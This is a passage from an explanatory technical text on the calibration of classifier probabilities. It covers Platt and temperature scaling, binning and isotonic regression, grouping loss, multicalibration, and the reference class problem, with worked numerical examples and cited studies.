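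*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of recalibration methods. It tests dozens of them in nearly 2,000 experiments, each with one trained model and one dataset, and compares them mainly by how much they lower squared error on test cases. Leaving the scores unchanged counts as one of the methods. For image classifiers, it beat fewer than one in five of its rivals. For classical two-class models on tabular data, it beat about half, and even the best method beat only about 60% of its rivals, so those models had little error for recalibration to remove.

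The 2017 figures for text come from networks that are small by present standards, and Berta and colleagues say they have yet to cover language models. A developer therefore cannot infer the size or direction of the error from the kind of network, and has to measure it.

### Platt scaling

John Platt proposed his method in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw output is not a probability. It works for any classifier that gives one number z for a yes-or-no question.

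1. Run the trained classifier on held-out cases and record each z with its label.
2. Find the two constants a and b for which the scores σ(az + b) have the lowest log loss on those cases.
3. For every new case, compute z as before and report σ(az + b).

If the fit gives a = 0.6 and b = −0.3, a logit of 2 becomes 0.9, and the score falls from 0.881 to 0.711. A value of a below 1 pulls logits towards zero, which corrects overconfidence. The b term shifts all logits up or down by the same amount, which helps if the network gives too many patients a high score for pneumonia.

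A formula with only two fitted constants rarely overfits, but it may have the wrong shape. It is exactly right if the logits of the positive and negative cases follow normal distributions with equal variance. If the variances differ, the true log-odds also contain a term in z². A variant called quadratic scaling adds this term and was among the three best methods on average in Berta and colleagues' two-class comparisons.

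A more basic mistake is to apply the formula to scores instead of logits, as scikit-learn's version does. Applied to logits, the formula leaves every score unchanged when a = 1 and b = 0, but no constants do this when it is applied to scores, because σ(as + b) cannot equal s at every score s. Applying it to scores therefore distorts a classifier that was already calibrated. On the classical two-class models in the benchmark, this version made the scores worse on average, while Platt scaling on logits was one of the best methods overall.

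### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling extends the idea to many classes by dividing every logit by a single constant, the temperature T, before softmax. The earlier example, which halved the logits (4, 2, 0), used T = 2. This lowered the cat score from 0.867 to 0.665 and kept the order of the classes. Someone who has only the scores can get the same result by taking the square root of each and dividing by the sum of the square roots.

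*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces temperature scaling to a 1958 test of calibration by the statistician David Cox. The method chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out cases. At that temperature, the average log loss on the real labels equals the average log loss expected if the rescaled scores were the true probabilities.

Suppose a two-class network gives each of 1,000 held-out cases logits of 2 and 0, so the top class always scores 0.881, but that class is correct in only 731 cases. The average log loss is 0.66, whereas it would be 0.37 if the top class were correct 88.1% of the time. Dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 2 lowers the top score to 0.731, which matches the accuracy. The actual loss and the loss expected from the scores are then both 0.58, and the fit is complete because no other temperature gives a lower actual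 loss.

The loss has a single minimum as long as the network misclassifies at least one held-out case. If it classifies all of them correctly, every reduction in T lowers the loss, and the fit pushes all top scores towards 1. A network that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 random cases. To keep the scores from being pushed to 1, Mattei and Loureiro suggest either adding a small penalty to the fit or forbidding temperatures below 1, though the second option leaves underconfident networks uncorrected.

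Temperature scaling never changes which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. Raising the temperature T makes the scores for every input more even, and lowering it makes them more extreme. The method therefore cannot repair a network that is overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others. Berta and colleagues describe a model that predicts 0.6 where the frequency is 0.5, and 0.9 where the frequency is 0.99. With two classes, correcting the first error requires an infinite temperature, and correcting the second requires a temperature of about 0.48.

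Temperature scaling also leaves a network as easy to fool as before. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues make this point in *LiST* (2026), a paper on training networks to resist small changes to their input. If a little noise changes the network's answer from cat to dog, it does so at every temperature, because temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the logits.

Matrix scaling is more flexible because each new logit is a weighted sum of all the old logits plus a constant, so it can correct a network's tendency to confuse two particular classes. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method of this form that keeps the top class for every possible set of logits, so any more flexible method that is guaranteed to preserve accuracy must be nonlinear.

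Flexible recalibration methods also need enough data. For 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 constants. When Guo and colleagues fitted them to 5,000 photographs, the ECE of their 110-layer ResNet rose from 0.165 to 0.255. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) reported that matrix scaling failed to converge on CIFAR-100. But a version with penalties that depend on the numbers of cases and classes ranked first on average in Berta and colleagues' comparisons with many classes, so the problem is overfitting rather than the number of constants as such.

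### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning divides the range of scores into bins and measures how often the event occurs among the held-out cases in each bin. It then gives that frequency, rather than a value computed from a formula, to every future case whose score falls in the bin. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with three scores, it would replace 0.95 with 0.86 and 0.80 with 0.75, and leave 0.60 unchanged.

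The method can correct errors of any shape, but each bin needs enough cases. As in measuring ECE, bins with equal numbers of cases are safer than bins of equal width. The ECE of a recalibrated classifier has to be measured on fresh cases, because it is exactly zero when computed with the same bins on the held-out cases that supplied the frequencies. Huang and colleagues also point out that zero ECE with one set of bins does not guarantee a small error with another.

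Isotonic regression sets the bins from the data, assuming that the frequency of positive labels never falls as the score rises. It finds the non-decreasing sequence of values with the lowest squared error against the labels. Suppose six held-out cases, in order of score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and the six new scores are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Six cases are too few to justify scores of 0 and 1, and one wrong prediction at either score makes the log loss infinite.

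Both methods are designed for yes-or-no questions. To use them with many classes, people usually recalibrate each class against all the others and then divide the results by their sum. This division can undo the recalibration. If the frequencies for cat, chicken and dog come out as 0.70, 0.20 and 0.30, dividing by 1.20 turns the measured 0.70 into 0.58. The procedure can also change the top class, which can reduce accuracy.

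Binning also discards information, and ECE does not measure this loss. Suppose half of all cases have a score of 0.6, half have 0.9, and both scores are correct. Putting every case in a single bin gives them all a score of 0.75. The ECE is still zero, but the expected squared error rises by 0.15², or 0.0225, because the classifier no longer separates the two groups. Berta and colleagues therefore rank methods by squared error. Applying a function to the scores cannot make a classifier better at telling cases apart, so any fall in squared error must come from better calibration, while a rise means information was lost. In their results, binning methods ranked well on ECE but often increased the squared error. Isotonic regression did better when its steps were joined with straight lines than in its ordinary form.

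### How much the methods repair

The table gives some of the ECEs that Guo and colleagues measured before and after recalibration.

| Data | Network | Before | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.1653 | 0.0266 | 0.0499 | 0.0126 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.0485 | 0.0648 | 0.0235 | 0.0202 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.0548 | 0.0436 | 0.0477 | 0.0186 |
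| News, 20 topics | 3-layer network | 0.0802 | 0.0360 | 0.0552 | 0.0411 |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | TreeLSTM | 0.0663 | 0.0193 | 0.0165 | 0.0184 |
| Reuters news, 8 topics | 3-layer network | 0.0085 | 0.0175 | 0.0115 | 0.0091 |

Dividing the logits by one constant removed more than nine tenths of the 110-layer ResNet's measured calibration error. Its overconfidence was therefore nearly uniform, as one would expect if training had only made all the logits too large. Histogram binning made LeNet's calibration worse, probably because 5,000 held-out photographs give each of 100 classes only about 50 examples. All three methods raised the ECE slightly on Reuters, but there was little error to remove, and with 2,189 test articles, changes this small may be due to chance.

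Temperature scaling also works on underconfident networks, with a T below 1. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021, so ConvNeXt went from having the higher error to having a slightly lower one. Hekler and colleagues got even lower errors on ImageNet with isotonic regression and with splines, which are smooth curves built from short pieces. On the medical images, the gains were small for three of the four sets, and temperature scaling was among the most reliable methods.

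Developers can also build the correction into training. Kalampalikis and colleagues let the last layer of a network learn more slowly than the rest, so that it recalibrates the network while the other layers are still changing. This worked about as well as separate recalibration and requires no held-out cases for the fit.

### A guarantee that needs no assumptions

These results come from particular datasets. In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) asked which recalibration methods can guarantee calibration for every population and every two-class classifier, assuming only that the held-out cases and the new case are independent random draws from the same population. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 90%, the new case's recalibrated score is within ε of the frequency of the event among all cases with that score. For a useful method,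 ε should shrink to zero as the number of held-out cases grows.

They prove that Platt scaling and temperature scaling cannot do this. Both map different old scores to different new ones, so they never group cases together. If the old scores vary continuously, no two held-out cases share a score, and each score has a single label, 0 or 1. Barber's argument then applies as it did to the photographs that never repeat: we cannot distinguish coin-toss labels from fixed ones, however much such data we have. For a 90% promise, Gupta and colleagues' bound keeps ε at 0.2 or above, however many held-out cases there are.

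Temperature scaling can still be very accurate, as the table shows. Its accuracy depends on the assumption that, in the population, the frequency changes gradually with the score, in roughly the way the formula allows.

Histogram binning avoids the assumption because its scores can take only a limited number of values. With ten bins there are ten possible scores, each shared by many held-out cases, and the frequency in each bin is an ordinary average that a sample can estimate. For a single bin with N held-out cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error of 0.05 or more to

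2e^(−2N × 0.05²)

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a bin's observed frequency is more than 0.05 from its true frequency is at most 5% if the bin has at least ln(40)/0.005, or 738, independent cases. For all ten bins to be within 0.05 together with 95% probability, each can have only a 0.5% chance of a larger error, which raises the requirement to 1,199 cases per bin, or about 12,000 in all. A hundred bins would require about 166,000 in all. For a margin of 0.01, a single bin needs 25 times as many cases, about 18,400.

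These numbers are safe for any frequency, but in practice fewer cases are usually enough. Going by the standard deviation of a sampled frequency, a bin needs about 385 cases if the event happens half the time and about 139 if it happens 90% of the time. Gupta and colleagues use a bound that accounts for the variance of the labels in each bin. For ten bins and a margin of 0.05, it requires about 1,970 cases at a frequency of 0.5 but about 550 at 0.99, so it improves on Hoeffding's bound when the outcome is nearly certain.

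The bins must not depend on the labels used to calculate the frequencies. Gupta and colleagues therefore use one part of the held-out data to set boundaries that put roughly equal numbers of cases in each bin, and the rest to calculate the frequency in each bin. The first part can stay the same size as the total grows.

With binning, the calibration guarantee covers only the average within each bin. A single bin for all patients needs the fewest cases to meet it, but gives every patient the same probability. More bins distinguish patients more finely, but leave fewer cases in each bin to estimate its frequency.

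### What the new number means

After histogram binning, a score of 0.86 means that 86% of the held-out cases in that bin were positive. The network's original score is used only to assign each case to a bin. If pneumonia occurred in 20% of the cases that a badly trained network scored 0.9 and in 80% of those it scored 0.1, binning would correctly replace those scores with 0.2 and 0.8. The method works the same way whether softmax, sigmoid or some other formula produced the original scores.

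Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers*, compare a classifier's output to the result of a flu test. A doctor works out the probability that a patient who tests positive has flu from how often people with and without flu test positive, rather than assuming that the patient has it. A classifier's output can be used in the same way. The cases for this calculation cannot come from the training set, because the network has adjusted its outputs to the labels of those cases, whereas for a new patient it has only the input. If the output was already close to the true probability, the procedure barely changes it.

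Platt scaling and temperature scaling change the meaning of the score in a similar way, but they take the frequency from a fitted curve. The estimate for a score of 0.9 therefore also draws on cases with scores of 0.7 or 0.99, which makes it steadier but dependent on the curve's formula.

Recalibration in any of these forms aims only to make the same-score reading accurate. How useful the new number is to a doctor judging a particular patient depends on how well the network separates patients with pneumonia from those without it. Dyrland and colleagues note that if the network's output has no relation to the true class, recalibration cannot create one. In that case, every patient is assigned the same probability, which is the overall share of patients with pneumonia.

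## Why a calibrated score can differ from the probability for that input

Recalibration can make a score match how often the event occurs among all the cases that receive that score, but the score can still be wrong for every one of them. Suppose a classifier's inputs are a patient's age group and whether they have a cough, and it gives 1,000 older patients a score of 0.7 for pneumonia. Of the 500 with a cough, 90% have pneumonia, and of the 500 without one, 50% do. That makes 450 + 250 = 700 cases, or exactly 70%, so the classifier is calibrated at this score. But the probability of pneumonia given both inputs is 0.9 for the patients with a cough and 0.5 for those without one, so the score is off by 0.2 for all 1,000 patients.

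No recalibration method can fix this, because these methods use only the score, and all these patients have the same score. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The classifier predicts pneumonia for everyone and is right 70% of the time, and a classifier that gave the correct 0.9 and 0.5 could do no better. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, show that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated, have the best possible accuracy and still give scores far from the conditional class probabilities. They also collect passages from well-regarded works that confuse calibrated scores with these probabilities, including a 2013 textbook by Kuhn and Johnson.

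A score of 0.7 is good enough for a hospital that wants to know how many of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia. Höltgen proves that scores correctly predict someone's total payoff if they are calibrated within each set of cases that have the same payoffs. But a doctor deciding whom to treat needs more than the score. Suppose treatment costs 0.8 per patient and prevents a loss of 1 from untreated pneumonia, so it is worthwhile when the probability of pneumonia is above 0.8. If the doctor relies on the score of 0.7, nobody is treated and the total loss is 700. Treating only the 500 patients with a cough costs 400, and the untreated cases among the rest cost 250, for a total of 650. Relying on a calibrated score is optimal only among rules that use no other information about the patient.

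### Calibrated forecasters who disagree

The easiest way to be calibrated is to predict the event's overall frequency for every case. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) compares forecasters in a place where rainy and dry days alternate. The table gives the average squared gap between forecast and observed frequency, which measures miscalibration, and the average squared error against the actual weather, called the Brier score.

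| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Miscalibration | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for deciding when to take an umbrella. A forecaster who says 75% on every rainy day and 25% on every dry day is miscalibrated, but these forecasts always distinguish rainy days from dry ones and have a quarter of the squared error.

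Two calibrated classifiers can also give the same patient different scores. We can add 1,000 younger patients to the example, half of them with a cough. Pneumonia occurs in 50% of the younger patients with a cough and 10% of those without. A classifier that uses only age gives older patients 0.7 and younger ones 0.3. A classifier that uses only cough gives 0.7 to patients with a cough and 0.3 to those without. Both are perfectly calibrated over the 2,000 patients. An older patient without a cough gets 0.7 from the first classifier and 0.3 from the second, but the frequency of pneumonia among such patients is 0.5.

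Gopalan and Hu discuss two forecasts, 60% and 30%, for the same day. Both can be calibrated without contradicting each other, because each is an average over a different set of days. Similarly, a patient given two different calibrated scores cannot use calibration to decide which to believe.

### Splitting the squared error

Let s be the score for a case, c the frequency of the event among all cases with that score, and q the conditional class probability for the input. The average squared error then splits into three parts:

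average (s − Y)² = average (s − c)² + average (c − q)² + average q(1 − q)

Let s be the score, Y the outcome (0 or 1), c the frequency of Y = 1 among cases with the same score, and q the frequency among cases with the same input. The mean squared error E[(s − Y)²] is the sum of miscalibration E[(s − c)²], grouping loss E[(c − q)²] and irreducible noise E[(q − Y)²]. Grouping loss comes from giving the same score to inputs with different frequencies. Irreducible noise remains even if every score equals q. The formula follows from writing s − Y as (s − c) + (c − q) + (q − Y), squaring it and averaging. The cross terms average to zero because q averages to c among cases with the same score, and Y averages to q among cases with the same input.

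For the 1,000 older patients, four possible pairs of scores give the following errors.

| Score with a cough | Score without | Miscalibration | Grouping loss | Noise | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Recalibration would change scores of 0.8 and 0.4 to the correct 0.9 and 0.5, but if a classifier gives everyone the same score, recalibration cannot bring its mean squared error below 0.21. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that recalibration leaves the grouping loss unchanged unless it merges scores with different outcome frequencies, which increases the loss.

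From labelled cases we can estimate the total error and the miscalibration, but only the sum of the noise and the grouping loss. For example, scoring every X-ray 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 in both worlds, but that error is all noise in the coin-toss world and all grouping loss in the fixed-label world.

A second independent label for each input would separate the two parts, which is why Lee and Barber's method relies on repeated inputs. Suppose we draw pairs of older patients with identical forms. If every form had a pneumonia frequency of 0.7, both patients would have pneumonia in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs. If half the forms had a frequency of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, both would have it in (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 53% of pairs. The difference, 0.04, is the grouping loss. Photographs hardly ever repeat, so their grouping loss has to be measured indirectly.

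### Grouping loss in neural networks

Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. Nobody knows the conditional class probability for one image, but they can measure how often a network is right in different regions of the input space.

1. Sort the labelled cases into 15 bins by the score of the top class.
2. In each bin, use half of the cases to train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits, that separates cases where the network tends to be right from cases where it tends to be wrong. The splits use the values in the network's last layer before the logits.
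3. On the other half, measure the share of correct predictions in each region and in the whole bin. The average squared difference between them is the part of the grouping loss that these regions capture.
4. Subtract the difference that chance would produce, using the same kind of correction as for calibration error, and the difference that arises because cases in one bin don't have exactly the same score.

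If the tree splits the 1,000 older patients by cough, the two groups have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.5, and the estimate equals the full grouping loss of 0.04. If it makes a cruder split, into regions with frequencies of 0.8 and 0.6, the estimate is 0.01. The true grouping loss can therefore be higher than the estimate.

They applied this to image networks trained on ImageNet and tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs, photographs with artificial snow, and ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They also tested BART, a language model, on sorting Yahoo Answers questions by topic. BART had trained on half of the topics. The table gives some of the results before and after isotonic regression.

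| Test data | Network | Miscalibration before | After | Grouping loss (at least) before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt Large | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ImageNet with snow | ConvNeXt Large | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| ImageNet-R | ConvNeXt Large | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| ImageNet-R | Vision Transformer L-16 | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| ImageNet-R | AlexNet | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
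| Yahoo, topics from training | BART | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Yahoo, new topics | BART | 0.091 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Recalibration removed the measured miscalibration everywhere but left the grouping loss about the same. A grouping loss of 0.060 means that the recalibrated scores are typically off by at least √0.060, or about 0.24, which is more than the 0.2 in the pneumonia example. A reliability diagram of the recalibrated ConvNeXt would still look almost perfect. The type of rendition probably accounts for some of the grouping loss, since at similar scores the networks did better than average on sketches and worse on tattoos and embroidery.

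On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the estimates were close to zero for nearly all networks. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the estimates are lower bounds, which would be near zero whether the grouping loss was small or the tree had failed to find it. In the fixed-label world, no tree would find anything. Perez-Lebel and colleagues say that identifying networks without grouping loss would also require an upper bound. AlexNet's low estimate on ImageNet-R is also weak evidence of a small grouping loss. It classified only 13% of the images correctly, which leaves less variation to find, and its cruder internal features may hide differences from the tree.

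### Calibration without knowledge

A good calibration record is also weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the events. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) treat forecasting as a game against an imaginary opponent, Nature, who picks the weather. The forecaster wins if the stated probabilities end up close to the observed frequencies.

A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can't guarantee calibration. An adversary who knows the rule and controls the weather can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast misses the observed frequency by at least 0.5. But a forecaster who picks forecasts partly at random can stay approximately calibrated in the long run for any sequence of weather. Foster and Vohra (2011) give a short proof in *Calibration*.

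1. Allow only the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and fix the number of days. Both players then have a finite number of strategies.
2. Imagine that Nature has to announce its strategy, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day, given the weather so far, and round it to the nearest allowed forecast. Over a long enough run, these forecasts are nearly calibrated.
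3. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy of Nature. By the minimax theorem of game theory, there must be a single randomised strategy that does well against all of them, with no announcement.

This strategy keeps the expected miscalibration, measured in squared gaps, at or below 1/k, and k can be as large as one likes.

The proof doesn't construct the strategy, but simple ones exist. Foster and Hart call one of them forecast hedging, and it uses only the record of past forecasts and weather. The forecaster looks for two neighbouring forecasts such that it has rained more often than forecast at the lower one and less often than forecast at the higher one. Suppose it has rained on 65% of the days with a forecast of 0.6 and on 60% of the days with a forecast of 0.7. The forecaster announces 0.6 with probability 2/3 and 0.7 with probability 1/3. A rainy day makes the record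 worse if the forecast was 0.6 and better if it was 0.7, and a dry day does the reverse. The gap at 0.7 is twice as large as the gap at 0.6, but the forecaster picks 0.7 half as often, so the two effects nearly cancel on average whether it rains or not.

Harder tests have the same problem. Sandroni studied tests that give a result after a finite number of days and almost always pass a forecaster who states the true probabilities. For each such test, a randomised method can almost always pass on any sequence of outcomes, with no knowledge of what produces them. Keeping the test secret helps little, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones.

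Calibration is still useful evidence about a classifier. The randomised forecaster can correct its record as it goes along because it learns each outcome before making the next forecast. A classifier with fixed weights cannot do this, since it scores thousands of held-out cases without learning any of their labels. If those cases are random draws from a population, Hoeffding's inequality implies that a good record on them will probably carry over to new cases from the same population. The randomised forecaster's record gives no such assurance, because future outcomes can follow any pattern.

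The result does mean that we can't infer from a forecaster's calibration that they understand the weather. Foster and Hart conclude that one should test expertise with the squared error rather than calibration. If every day has an independent 50% chance of rain, no forecaster's squared error can stay below 0.25 in the long run. But if the weather has patterns, a forecaster who recognises them can do better. For example, if rain nearly always lasts exactly two days, a forecaster who notices this can group together days whose outcome is 90% predictable, which lowers the squared error on those days to 0.09.

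Foster and Hart also show that a forecaster can become calibrated without giving up such expertise. Their method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. On any sequence of weather, this lowers the squared error by about the amount of the original miscalibration. The method is histogram binning done day by day. The probability a forecaster gives to a group of similar days is therefore easy to correct, and the forecaster's skill lies in grouping the days.

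### Calibration within many groups

One response to hidden differences is to require the score to be calibrated on subsets of the inputs as well. Foster and Vohra describe weather that alternates between two dry days and two rainy days, with a constant forecast of a 50% chance of rain. The forecast matches the frequency of rain over all days, over the odd days and over the even days. But it always rains after two dry days, so the forecast would fail a check on only the days that follow two dry ones.

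Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, apply this idea to predictions about people, out of concern about discrimination. A lender that gives every member of a poor community the community's average repayment rate is calibrated for that community, but it turns away the members who would repay. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call a classifier multicalibrated with respect to a collection of groups, which can overlap, if it is approximately calibrated within each group.

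Their method for producing such scores starts by giving everyone a score of 0.5. Then, for each score within each group, it compares the score with the observed frequency. If the gap exceeds a tolerance, it moves those people's scores by the size of the gap. It repeats this until no gap exceeds the tolerance. The table shows the method applied to the 2,000 patients when the groups are older patients, younger patients, patients with a cough and patients without one.

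| Patients | Start | After the age groups | After the cough groups | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, cough | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Older, no cough | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Younger, cough | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Younger, no cough | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After the method corrects the scores for the age groups, patients with a cough have a score of either 0.7 or 0.3. Pneumonia is present in 90% of those scored 0.7 and 50% of those scored 0.3, so the method corrects the two scores separately. It ends with the right probability for every form, even though no group consisted of, for example, older patients with a cough.

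The procedure always stops. Correcting a gap of size d for a share w of the population reduces the average squared distance from the true frequencies by w × d². That distance is at most 0.25 at the start. If every correction covers at least 5% of the population and a gap of at least 0.1, each one reduces the distance by at least 0.0005, so there can be at most 500 corrections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that one can make any existing classifier multicalibrated with almost no increase in squared error.

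Even a multicalibrated score can differ from the probability for an individual form. Suppose pneumonia occurs in 90% of older patients with a cough and 50% of those without, while the younger patients have the opposite pattern, with 50% and 90%. The frequency is then 70% among older patients, younger patients, patients with a cough and patients without one. A score of 0.7 for all 2,000 patients is calibrated within all four groups but differs from each patient's probability by 0.2.

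Adding the four combinations of age and cough as groups would expose the error, but undetected differences could remain within finer combinations. If we keep splitting, each possible input becomes its own group, and for photographs every group would contain a single image. Barber's theorem applies there. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also note that calibration for every subpopulation would require essentially perfect predictions, which a small sample cannot provide. If a set of people turns out to have done better than their scores, it may be impossible to tell whether the classifier overlooked something or those people were lucky. The researchers therefore require calibration only for groups that a simple rule can pick out from the data in advance, such as a combination of four attributes, and that make up at least some minimum share of the population.

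The smallest group's share of the population affects the amount of labelled data needed more than the number of groups does. The number of labelled cases in the guarantee grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, but also with 1/γ^1.5, where γ is the smallest group's share. With twenty independent yes-or-no attributes, each true of half the population, there are 40 groups defined by one attribute, each covering half the population, and 77,520 groups defined by four attributes, each covering a sixteenth. Moving from the first set of groups to the second roughly triples the logarithm, and the smaller group size multiplies the requirement by about 23, so around 70 times as many labelled cases are needed. Computing time also grows in proportion to the number of groups, and large savings are probably impossible without some structure in the groups or the outcomes. According to *Low-Degree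 Multicalibration* (2022), the data and computation needed for full multicalibration also grow exponentially with the number of classes.

Someone also has to choose the groups, and may miss the ones that matter. *Clustered Calibration* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2025) instead forms groups by clustering cases according to the trained model's internal representation of them. It fits a separate Platt-style correction for each cluster, held close to a common correction so that small clusters don't overfit. On six tabular datasets and several image and text datasets, its log loss and squared error were as good as or better than those of strong methods that use a single correction. The gains were most consistent on tabular data. The method gives no guarantee like that of multicalibration, and it can find only differences that the model's representation already reflects.

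### Many labels for one input

Some datasets have many labels for each input, so one can compare a score directly with the label frequency for that input. CIFAR-10H has an average of 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. ChaosNLI has 100 human judgements for each of its hard-to-classify sentence pairs. The annotators decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If 70% of people would choose an answer, the share choosing it has a standard deviation of about 0.05 among 100 annotators and about 0.06 among 51.

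Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, used both datasets to test recalibration. He trained three sizes of ResNet for photographs and adapted three versions of the language model BERT for sentences. For each network, he fitted one temperature in the usual way, on held-out cases with a single label each, and another to the annotators' shares on half of the many-label data. He then compared the two temperatures on the other half, using the squared difference between the scores and the annotators' shares, summed over the classes.

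The usual temperature did worse than the one fitted to the shares in all nine comparisons, by an average of 0.079 for sentences and 0.003 for photographs. The temperature fitted to the shares was always higher, by a factor of about 1.3 for photographs and 2.2 to 3.5 for sentences, so the usual one left the networks too confident. Isotonic regression gave similar results.

Having only one label per case does not by itself explain the gap. If the label is the answer of one randomly chosen annotator, expected log loss is lowest when the scores equal the shares of annotators choosing each answer, so fitting a temperature to enough such cases should give nearly the same result as fitting it to the shares. But developers usually take a majority vote. If 60% of people choose "implies" for some pair of sentences, the majority label is "implies" practically every time, and the best score for predicting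 that label is close to 1 instead of 0.6. The two temperatures were also fitted to different items, and those in ChaosNLI are unusually ambiguous, which may account for some of the gap. The networks also agreed with the majority answer only 50% to 53% of the time on the part of ChaosNLI with the largest gaps.

The gap measures only how much a better temperature would help, so a small gap doesn't mean that the scores match the annotators' shares. For the middle-sized ResNet, the squared difference between the two was 0.139 with the usual temperature and 0.136 with the better one. Changing the temperature could therefore remove very little of the difference. Much of it probably comes from the 11% of photographs that the network misclassified.

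Whether a classifier's scores should match the annotators' shares depends on what the label means. If Y is the answer a randomly chosen person would give, the share of annotators who choose a class estimates its conditional probability given the input. That seems a reasonable target for ChaosNLI, since there may be no fact about whether one sentence implies another beyond how competent speakers judge it. The shares still depend on who the annotators are, and Dogah points out that both datasets reflect the answers of English-speaking participants.

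A photograph in CIFAR-10H shows a particular animal or vehicle, even if it is blurry and people disagree about what it shows. With medical images, the share of doctors who choose a diagnosis can be far from the frequency of the disease among patients with similar images. If 40 of 51 doctors read a scan as pneumonia, their share is 0.78, but the frequency of pneumonia among patients with such a scan could be 0.5 or 0.95. A classifier trained on doctors' readings estimates the share of doctors, while one trained on laboratory results estimates the frequency of the disease. Both might give the scan a score of 0.78, but if only half of such patients had pneumonia, only the second classifier would be wrong.

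## Probability for a single case and the choice of reference class

Suppose a classifier's score of 0.78 for a scan equals the frequency of pneumonia among all patients with that scan. One of these patients is a 30-year-old non-smoker with no fever. The frequency might be 0.4 among patients with the same scan, age and temperature, and 0.3 among the non-smokers in that group. All three numbers are correct frequencies, and the patient belongs to all three groups. The single-case reading, which takes the score as the probability that this patient has pneumonia now, requires one number, but the frequencies don't determine which one.

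### One case, many classes

To give a single event a probability, one must first put it into a class of similar events, but every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this difficulty, known as the reference class problem, in 1949. He advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

That advice does not always give an answer. In the earlier example with age and cough, pneumonia occurred in 70% of the older patients and 30% of the patients without a cough. An older patient without a cough belongs to both groups, and neither group contains the other. Reichenbach held that no formal rule settles such a case and that one has to collect data on the overlap. The two percentages still limit the frequency in the overlap. At most 500 of the 700 older patients with pneumonia can have a cough, so at least 200 of the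 500 older patients without a cough have pneumonia. Only 300 patients without a cough have pneumonia, so the frequency in the overlap is between 0.4 and 0.6.

Narrowing the reference class also tends to make its frequencies less reliable. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers the risk that a man named Sam will die in the next twelve months. An insurer could match Sam with people of the same age, sex, smoking habits, diet and physical activity, and count the deaths among them. Each further trait makes the group more like Sam but also smaller, until only Sam is left and the frequency of death is 0 or 1. The frequency might settle at a stable value before then, which Dawid calls the "deep" risk. He sees little evidence that such a value exists, and the evidence would be hard to collect because the matching people run out.

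One could also keep dividing the class until no further division would produce parts with different frequencies. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that finite data and computation are not enough to find such a class, or even to verify that a given class qualifies, because the condition covers every possible way of dividing the cases.

A single case can also get several probabilities without any narrowing of the class. In another of Dawid's examples, a student named Karl is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose Karl has failed 10% of his other exams and 40% of the other students failed statistics. Someone who knows only Karl's record should put his risk of failing at 10%, and someone who knows only the exam's record should put it at 40%. Someone with the full table of results should estimate Karl's ability relative to the other students and the difficulty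 of statistics relative to other exams, and will usually arrive at a third number.

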